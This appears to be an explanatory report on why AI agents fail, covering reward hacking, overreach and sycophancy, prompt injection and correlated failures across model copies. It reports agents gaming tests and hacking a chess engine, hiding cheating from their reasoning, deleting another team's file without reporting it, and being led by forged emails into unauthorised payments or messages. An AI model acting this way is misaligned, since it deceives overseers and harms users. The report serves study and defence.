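An agent can reason well and still choose badly if somebody gives it false information. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts sent it reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would sooner or later contradict an honest report.

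Anthropic compared each model with two simple policies, one that trusted every scout's report and one that ignored the lying scout once two others had contradicted it. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy on routes fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5, a larger and newer model, stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally came closer to the policy that ignored the liar.

It makes sense that more capable agents do better here, because the listener has to notice a contradiction, remember who caused it and discount that source later. Errors still compound at an accuracy of 0.85. If decisions were independent, the listener would get ten in a row right about 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% at 0.62. The test is also favourable to the listener, who would have much less evidence against a liar whose reports nobody else could check, or against two liars who agreed with each other.

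Anthropic also found that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own motives, but that models tend not to act on this unless prompted. If so, fixing some of the remaining errors may require deliberate training. Simply making agents more suspicious could cause other mistakes, since groups of agents sometimes go wrong by discounting the one member who has the decisive fact.

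### When people check less

Fewer errors by the agent do not guarantee fewer errors in the finished work, because people may respond by checking less. The rate that matters to a customer is

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share caught)

If an agent errs in 1% of its actions and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 0.2% of actions contain uncaught errors. If a better model errs in only 0.2% of actions but the reviewer stops checking, the uncaught rate is still 0.2%. The fivefold improvement in the model saves the reviewer's time but doesn't reduce uncaught errors.

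The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch for the rare failure, but people cannot stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. Operators also lose the skills they need to take over, because they no longer practise them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

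*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the agent and stepping in. The study did not measure how many errors either group caught, so it can't show whether this change made them safer.

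A decline in checking can offset only so much improvement in the model. Once nobody checks its work, any further drop in its error rate reduces the errors that reach customers by the same amount. In the example, a model with an error rate below 0.2% and no reviewer is safer than the old model with a good reviewer.

Reviewers' attention may also fall more slowly than agents' error rate. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment resembling baggage screening, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Even so, the share of all images with a missed target fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. This doesn't establish the same for agents, because their mistakes can be harder to recognise than an object in a picture and their reviewers may stop checking altogether.

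Software can do some of the checking, which avoids lapses caused by human boredom. In the planning test that GPT-4 failed, stronger reasoning models produced a fully valid trip about 10% of the time, and adding external programs that checked the plans raised this to about 65%. A second model can also review an agent's work. METR (2026) had one model monitor another for signs of a second task besides the one assigned, and found that accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two. That experiment tested for hidden aims rather than honest mistakes, but a weak checker will probably also struggle to catch a strong agent's subtle errors. A checker as strong as the agent may miss the same errors the agent does.

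Automatic checks also raise false alarms, which make up a growing share of all alarms as real errors become rarer. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct actions. In 100,000 actions with a 1% error rate, it raises 800 true alarms and 990 false ones. At an error rate of 0.2%, it raises 160 true alarms and 998 false ones, so about six out of seven are false. A person who has to review every alarm may soon start dismissing them.

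A company can have people review only the actions that could do the most damage, such as large payments and permanent deletions. If those make up 2% of an agent's actions, a reviewer can examine each one closely in the time it would take to glance at everything. This works when the company knows in advance which actions are dangerous, but a harmless-looking step early in a task can cause a serious loss later.

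Picking out the actions most likely to be wrong is harder. An agent's expressions of doubt might help, but their frequency varies by developer. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody labelled the correct answers for doubt, so it is unclear whether models express it more often when they are wrong.

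Running the agent twice and comparing the results would expose intermittent errors, but not those it makes every time. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on these questions were ones it made every time. Rewording the request may work better. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer, the model erred on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly all six times.

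## Cheating, overreach and manipulation of a single agent

An agent that can do a job properly may still fake the result, delete files without permission, or obey a stranger's instructions hidden in an email. Greater skill does not reliably prevent any of these faults. What an agent's training rewarded heavily influences whether it cheats or oversteps, and a stranger who tries harder is more likely to redirect it.

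### How training can reward a shortcut

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests so that a broken program passes. Testers often call this cheating.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes whatever earned a reward more likely to happen again. The reward often comes from an automatic check. Suppose an honest attempt passes the check with probability s, a shortcut works with probability h, and the check catches a fraction d of the working shortcuts. If a caught shortcut earns nothing, training favours cheating when

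h(1 − d) > s

Greater skill alone could make an agent cheat more or less. For example, an agent might solve a task honestly 30% of the time and also have a shortcut that works 90% of the time and goes unnoticed half the time. The shortcut then earns a reward in 45% of attempts, so training pushes the agent towards it. If honest attempts start to succeed 60% of the time, they earn a reward more often than the shortcut. But a more skilled agent may also find shortcuts that work more often or are harder to catch, and its developer will probably give it harder tasks, where most honest attempts fail again.

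The check only approximates what the developer wants. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments in which training a model harder on such an approximation first improved its true performance and then reduced it.

On this account, agents will cheat most when they cannot succeed honestly, and some cases fit that prediction. Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine far stronger than they were. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its runs. We would expect this difference if more skilled agents find more shortcuts, but the two models were also trained differently.

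The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally ran a similar experiment when it misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, and set off a security alert (AISI, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, July 2026). The attempt did no damage, but it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

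### Cheating rates within and between developers

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker's cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. The table combines rates from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

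| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, and each company's two models in the table cheated at nearly the same rate. This suggests that something a developer does to all its models, most likely in training, affects cheating more than an individual model's skill does.

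Google's results are harder to interpret because the improvement could come from skill or from training. Both Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Neon cheated at a very different rate from Hydrogen, a model of the same generation, with one cheating more than twice as often as the other, so a customer can't assume that a low rate for one model applies to others in its generation.

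AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, and also points to training as a major influence. Every model it tested tried to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%, and with 475 runs each, the differences between them could easily be chance. These models are older than those in Gray Swan's table and their tasks involved hacking, so comparing the two sets of rates doesn't show whether OpenAI's models have improved.

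Low scores may also make a model look safer than it is if the model can tell when it is being tested. Großmann cites a study in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from memorising them but not from recognising that they are being tested.

Cheating can do more harm even if models don't cheat more often. AISI warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more damaging, and NIST, the US standards agency, has given a similar warning. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious kinds of misalignment.

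Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. Models sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, as did an agent in the OpenAI group that attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Telling agents not to cheat works better, but unevenly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced this to 8.5%. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under that prompt, and warnings made four models cheat more. Some of the cheating also moved from searching the web for answers to probing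 the test's own systems, so warning an agent against one shortcut may lead it to try another.

### Overreach in tests and in ordinary use

Overreach means pursuing a goal the user wants by going beyond what the user authorised. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared store of program files. According to Faisal, one agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A more skilled agent would find large files more quickly, but it would also need to check who was using them before deleting them.

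Users complain about overreach more than about faked results. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and only 6.0% as reward hacking, with some reports given more than one label. It rated 3.4% of the incidents as irreversible or critical. The true proportions may be very different, because nobody has verified the reports and users notice a missing file more readily than a rigged test.

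The most serious known cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask an agent to break into computer systems. By early August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had said that their models hacked real organisations during such tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four of the company's cases. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulations, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

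Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned even though the models had false information, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Greater skill would help a model notice such evidence, but would also make it better at breaking into real systems if it ignored the evidence.

In August, AISI reported that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its evaluations (Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*). The institute responded by building tighter controls on internet access and a monitor meant to block harmful actions as they happen. Unlike retraining, these measures can limit the damage from any model, including one whose faults nobody has found yet.

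### Sycophancy across three generations of Gemini

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy in larger and smaller Gemini models from three generations, using 350 prompts that invited either praise or agreement with something false or unethical. Another AI model scored each response from 1 (no sycophancy) to 5.

In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, averaging 1.94 against 1.71. In generation 3.0 the order reversed, with Pro at 1.46 and Flash at 1.53. Size evidently has no fixed effect on sycophancy. Keough suggests that Google may have changed its training methods between the two generations, but could not confirm this.

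Those averages include runs in which the model had instructions to resist false claims. Without such instructions, average sycophancy rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in 3.0, leaving the newest models no better than the oldest. The newest models were also still prone to sycophancy when users demanded praise. The larger Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 3.19 in those cases, compared with 2.64 for Flash.

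A short instruction to put truth above agreement reduced the average score across all the models from 2.21 to 1.16, close to the minimum of 1, and the average for demands for praise from 3.27 to 1.28. This is consistent with Canale's finding that a modest amount of training corrects sycophancy even in a large model. But every prompt in the audit pushed the model to agree with the user when it shouldn't, so the audit didn't test whether the same instruction makes a model argue with users who are right.

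The exact scores may be unreliable. The judge was one of the Gemini models under test, and its sycophancy scores correlated at only 0.23 with those of a five-person panel of Keough, three relatives and one other person Keough knew. The rise in generation 2.5 is large enough to be credible despite most of these problems, but the gap between Pro and Flash in generation 3.0 may not be.

### Why prompt injection is hard to eliminate

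Prompt injection, unlike cheating and sycophancy, requires an attacker, who writes instructions that an agent later reads in a web page, document or email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that training agents to treat everything they read as information and never as a command cannot work in general, because useful agents have to act on what they read.

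They give the example of an email asking for a travel refund and stating that the head of department has approved it. If the statement is true, the agent should pay. An agent that ignored all such statements would resist forgeries but also leave genuine refunds unpaid.

Suppose a genuine request and a forged one look identical to the agent, even after every check it can make. It must then treat both alike, and pay each with the same probability p. It pays the forgery with probability p and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p, so

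chance of paying the forgery + chance of refusing the genuine request = 1

Training can raise or lower p, but it can't make both errors rare. Greater skill doesn't help either, because we assume the evidence contains nothing extra for a more skilled agent to notice.

The proof does not show that such identical pairs always exist. If the agent can look up the approval in a record that only the head of department can change, forged and genuine requests no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, but expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy. They argue that each method of checking covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims. Their prediction is about how companies will deploy agents, and a company could avoid much of the problem by not letting its agents act on claims they cannot check.

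A company might instead accept some fraud. If paying a genuine refund request without delay is worth $5 to the company and paying a forged one costs it $500, automatic payment is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 1 request in 100 is forged. But attackers decide how many forgeries to send, and automatic payment gives them a reason to send more.

### Falling success rates and adapting attackers

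Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had authorised it only to read and summarise messages, so any reply it sent counted as a failure. It failed in 0.67% of cases against a fixed set of misleading emails. They then had the same model act as the attacker and revise its emails after each unsuccessful attempt, with up to 15 attempts in each of three runs. At least one email succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios.

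The attacker could see the assistant's standing instructions, which a real outsider might not be able to do. Even so, a very low failure rate on a fixed test is little guide to how the assistant would do against an attacker who adapts. Similarly, in older results from Ren and colleagues, more capable models did better on fixed sets of tricky questions but not against jailbreaks.

There is also evidence of progress. Emails written to fool Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% of cases and on the newer GPT-5.4 in 63.3%. Nobody had adapted the emails to either GPT model, so an attacker who did so might succeed more often. In another test, a colleague's email asked the agent to do two things, only one of which it had permission to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised message to an outsider in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user stated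 that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

Training a model to resist injections can have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an open Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained to resist injections. Neither version followed any of about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest, but the trained version reported only 54.6% of them to the user, compared with 89.8% for the original. The trained version was also more likely to send emails without permission. In one set of cases where the email falsely claimed authorisation, it did so 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the original.

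Public competitions give a rough idea of what human attackers can achieve. In a contest in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). Every agent failed at least once (The Decoder, *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*). In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded.

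Models may have improved more than the two contests suggest, because attackers also had more than 19 months to learn and the contests set different tasks. The 2026 figure combines prompt injections with jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, but it does show that attackers were still succeeding regularly against current models.

Success rates varied much more between models than between contests. In November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after 6 attempts on the weakest model and 231 on the strongest. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and some are much better than others. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at all.

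For a criminal, the question is whether an attack pays. It does when

success rate × gain from a success > cost of an attempt

If each attempt costs 10 cents, an attacker spends about 88 cents on average for each success against the weakest model and $33 against the strongest. Training that lowers the success rate this far would protect agents that handle small refunds, but not those that can transfer thousands of dollars. The cost of an attempt may also fall as attackers get better and cheaper models to write their emails.

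Better training has thus made more lasting progress against cheating and sycophancy than against injection. When a developer discovers that its agents are cheating, it can fix the check that rewarded them, and no outsider is trying to undo the fix. The low rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models suggest that such fixes can greatly reduce cheating on ordinary tasks. But developers have to continue this work with each release, as the setback in Gemini 2.5 shows, and the evidence that it works is weakest for tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly.

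Prompt injection remains a risk as models improve because attackers adapt to each improvement. Developers can stay ahead for a time, and choosing a more resistant model helps customers a lot, but a low attack success rate this year is weak evidence that the rate will be low next year. Companies can rely more on limits that hold even when an attack succeeds, such as requiring a person to approve any payment to a new account.

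## Why copies of one model fail together

An attacker who writes an email that redirects one company's agent can send it to every other company that uses the same model, and it may well work on most of their agents. Ordinary mistakes can also repeat across copies, because the copies share their weights. Given the same context and settings, every copy has the same chance of making each choice, so if the model has a 95% chance of approving a particular forged invoice, about 95 out of 100 copies will approve it.

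Companies give their agents different instructions and records, but these differences make copies of a model less likely to fail together only if they are relevant to the decision. An agent at a furniture shop and one at a fishmonger's process different invoices, but this doesn't make either better at spotting forged bank details.

Anthropic calls agents "low variance" and gives several examples. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started work at once, and 18 gave their code branch (a separate line of work) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic told a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or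 a compiler that can compile itself. The agents in the group could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

An agent can harm a group by doing something that would be harmless if it were alone. For example, the name "mvp-game-loop" is fine until a second agent picks it. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

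These experiments probably exaggerate how alike agents will be in ordinary use, since the agents had the same task and often the same instructions. Anthropic expects more variety among deployed agents, which will have different backgrounds and won't all run on its models. It still expects agents that face the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Systematic and random error

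Copies don't repeat every mistake. Suppose several copies of a model estimate how many loaves a bakery will sell tomorrow. The model tends to guess 6 too many, and each copy's guess also varies at random around that tendency, with a standard deviation of 8. If the bakery averages the guesses of n copies,

expected squared error = (systematic error)² + (random variance) / n

Averaging the answers of several copies reduces their random error but not the systematic error they all share. Suppose the squared systematic error is 36 and the variance of the random error is 64. The expected squared error is then 36 + 64 = 100 for one copy and 36 + 64/16 = 40 for the average of 16 copies, if their random errors are independent. No number of copies can bring it below 36.

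*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured the systematic and random parts of a model's error by giving it the same question at least 30 times. Repeatedly choosing the same wrong answer counted as systematic error, and giving inconsistent answers counted as random error. The random share was larger on questions that took more reasoning, but those questions were also harder. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning also had a larger random share, although they were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning. When asked the same question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

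Hägele and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, a smaller share of their errors was random, so when a larger model gets an easy question wrong, its copies are more likely to get it wrong too. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. These models date from 2025, but Kelly and colleagues' more recent test of easy questions fits the pattern, since GPT-6.2 Astra repeated nearly all of its errors every time.

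On harder tasks, copies that disagree can correct one another. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the random error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the systematic error stayed the same. Averaging works only if the answers can be combined before an agent acts, so it can't correct a payment that an agent has already sent.

Random errors can also arrive together. If a four-option question is so hard that a model can only guess, about 75 of 100 copies will get it wrong, even though they won't agree on an answer. What makes copies fail at the same time is that some cases are much more likely than others to defeat the model. For copies with the same set-up that work separately, the correlation between their failures is

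ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p))

where q is the chance that a copy fails on a particular case, Var(q) is how much that chance varies between cases, and p is its average. If every case carries the same 1% risk, ρ is 0. If the model always fails on 1% of cases and never on the others, ρ is 1. A model with half its failures of each kind has a ρ of about 0.5.

### When simultaneous failure does more damage

Suppose 100 pharmacies in a region use copies of one model to order medicines, and each copy fails to place its order on 1% of days. On average, one pharmacy a day misses its order, whether the copies fail independently or all on the same days. If they fail independently, no pharmacy misses its order on 37% of days, and more than ten miss theirs on about one day in 160 million. If they all fail on the same days, all 100 pharmacies miss their orders on one day in 100.

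If the wholesaler can always send a courier for $500, the failures cost an average of $500 a day whether or not they are correlated. Correlation matters if the wholesaler's emergency stock covers only ten pharmacies, because ten missed orders are then an inconvenience but 100 leave patients without medicine. In general, correlation raises the average damage when damage grows faster than the number of failures.

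The table assumes that damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so one failure alone does 1 unit of damage and ten at once do 100.

| Copies | Failure rate | Average failures a day | Average damage if independent | Average damage if identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 2.0 | 1,000 |

Even if the copies always fail together, a model that is ten times more reliable cuts the average damage tenfold, though each joint failure does as much damage as before. But if ten times as many pharmacies use the model because it is more reliable, average damage rises to ten times what it was with the old model. If the copies failed independently, average damage would stay the same as with the old model.

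Damage can't grow with the square forever, so the last row may overstate the problem. Correlation can even help when one failure does all the damage and further failures add none. Suppose any one of 100 agents can halt trading on a stock exchange, and each raises a false alarm on 1% of days. Independent agents would halt trading on 63% of days, while identical agents would halt it on only 1%.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

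Correlation also limits how much a group of copies can know. The average of n equally variable errors with pairwise correlation ρ has a variance of

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

where σ² is the variance of a single error. The average of m independent errors has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ. Even a small correlation therefore puts a low ceiling on what extra copies can add.

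| Correlation ρ | 10 copies | 100 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trade in a prediction market. Traders in such a market buy shares that pay out if a given answer is right, so the price reflects the group's view of how likely that answer is. Each copy started with $100 and traded on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, each with one true and one false answer. The correlation between copies was 0.70, which by the formula makes the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

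The market was right on 67.6% of questions, give or take 5.2 points, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. That margin is too wide to show that the market did worse, but if trading helped at all, it didn't help much. Adding traders made no clear difference, as markets of 5 to 40 copies all scored between 66.0% and 69.6%.

The copies could have followed one another because they saw the current price before each trade, but the correlation was still 0.59 when Begin and colleagues ran copies separately. Most of it must therefore come from the model and the questions. The questions probably inflate the correlation, since TruthfulQA is full of popular misconceptions that can mislead every copy in the same way.

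Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, another open model, this stage raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1% and the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. These figures also show which errors disappeared. If each copy has an error rate p, the chance that two copies are both wrong is

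p² + ρp(1 − p)

which fell only from about 20% to 18%. The chance that one particular copy was wrong and the other right fell from about 12% to 4%. The training thus removed nearly two-thirds of the errors that a second copy could have caught, but only about a seventh of those that both copies made.

On this test, then, a better model made fewer errors, but a second copy of it was less useful as a check. Hägele and colleagues found almost the reverse on the hardest questions, where systematic error fell faster than random error as models got larger. Size and preference training may have different effects, and the newest models have more of both, so it is hard to predict from these studies whether their remaining errors will be more correlated.

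The effective number doesn't show how many copies will fail together in the worst cases. One model might always fail on 0.5% of cases and fail at random on the others often enough to bring its overall failure rate to 1%. A second might fail half the time on 2% of cases and never on the rest. Both have a failure rate of 1% and a correlation of about 0.5. With 100 copies of the first model, all 100 fail together once in 200 cases. With the second model, that practically never happens, but about 50 copies fail together once in 50 cases. If the wholesaler can cover only ten pharmacies, the second model causes shortages four times as often.

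### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, are not language-model agents, but they run common software. They show how a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average while its cars still make the same mistakes as each other. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271 million miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million miles also found a large reduction.

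Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways, where its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. On April 19, 2026, cars in Phoenix did this five times, passing signs that marked closed ramps. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 of its freeway-capable cars had the defect.

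Every car had the same flaw, but only seven entered the closed lanes on May 18 because the rest were driving elsewhere and did not meet the situation that triggers it. If a forged invoice reached a thousand firms using the same model in one morning, all the copies would face the same situation at once.

Waymo stopped freeway rides, updated every car between June 16 and June 29, and began to resume the rides on June 25. Shared software has an advantage here, because nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers in two weeks. But the repair was incomplete. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on November 5, three cars entered the same closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

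On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson who cited "recurring incursions" into zones with construction workers present. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued. According to Potter, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101.

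The November 5 incident alone proves little about shared software, because three human drivers might also follow one another into a badly marked closure. Similar incidents in two states are stronger evidence. When a person drives into a closure, the police can fine that driver and leave everyone else on the road, but California had little to gain from removing only the three cars, because any replacement would have run much the same software. A few mistakes therefore ended freeway service for every passenger, even in states whose regulators had not acted.

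### Limiting shared failures

Giving copies different instructions can make them differ. Begin and colleagues assigned each of ten forecasters a role, such as sceptic or subject expert, which cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 and raised the effective number of forecasters from 1.6 to 2.1. Accuracy did not clearly change. Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities also suggests that the way copies are set up matters. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 21 vulnerabilities when each worked alone on assigned code, and 266 when they worked as a group and chose where to look. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found both ways, though the group also searched more code and used about four times as much computation.

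Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also reduces correlation. Begin and colleagues found that correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 as temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5, correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9%. The effective number roughly doubled between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5 because the copies made more random errors, so a company that aimed only for a high effective number could make worse decisions.

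Randomness is more useful when the problem is caused by many agents acting at once. In a crowded job queue, each agent could wait a random time before asking again. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents agree on rules for using a resource, but whether they would follow the rules depends on the model and its instructions.

**Staged updates** expose a few copies to a new version before the rest receive it. They are less likely to catch rare flaws. Suppose a flaw affects 1 task in 100,000 and each copy does 100 tasks a day. Ten copies running the new version for a week would have a 7% chance of encountering the flaw, while 100 copies running it for a month would have a 95% chance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns a flaw in Waymo software released on August 20, 2025. The first event in the report's chronology is from September 22, when a car slowed for a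 school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, so a trial of a week or two might well have missed the flaw. Staging also does little against an attacker who waits until every copy has the update.

The most direct remedy is to use different models. This reduced the correlation to 0.40 in Begin and colleagues' tests, but the benefit depends on how many errors different developers' models share. Two versions from one developer may share many errors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a flaw in both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. On faster roads, the system could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

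Using more than one model can also make shortages more common. Suppose half of the 100 pharmacies switch to a second model that fails independently of the first, but on 2% of days. All 100 orders now go missing on one day in 5,000 instead of one in 100. But at least 50 orders go missing whenever either model fails, which happens on about 3% of days, and the emergency stock covers only ten pharmacies. Shortages become smaller but three times as common. With ten independent models that each serve ten pharmacies and fail on 1% of days, the stock could cover the failure of any one model, and shortages would occur on about 0.4% of days.

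Pharmacies have little reason to use different models from one another. Each benefits most from choosing the most reliable model, and a regional shortage mostly harms other people. Developers have little reason to encourage variety either, since each wants every pharmacy to choose its model. A regulator or a large insurer could reward variety, but would first need to know which model each firm uses.

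A circuit breaker limits the damage after a failure has begun by stopping activity when something looks wrong. The wholesaler could switch pharmacies to manual ordering once five orders had gone missing. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a version for driverless cars. During a public safety incident, cars inside a designated area must leave and no others may enter. A similar rule, triggered when the first car entered a closure, might have kept out cars far enough behind it.

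A circuit breaker works whatever the flaw is, and it doesn't become obsolete when a new model arrives. But it needs a signal that the faulty agents don't control, and it has to act before most of the damage is done. If all 100 orders fail in the same minute, the first five failures can't serve as an early warning. The people affected also need another way to get the work done. Waymo's passengers could still travel on city streets, but a pharmacy that switched off its agent would need someone who still knew how to order medicine.

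## Whether different models make the same errors as they get better

A pharmacy chain worried that all its branches could fail on the same day might buy half its AI agents from another developer. Models from different developers don't share weights, but their training data overlap and their developers use similar methods. If the models make the same mistakes anyway, the chain still has an algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one model or on models that behave alike.

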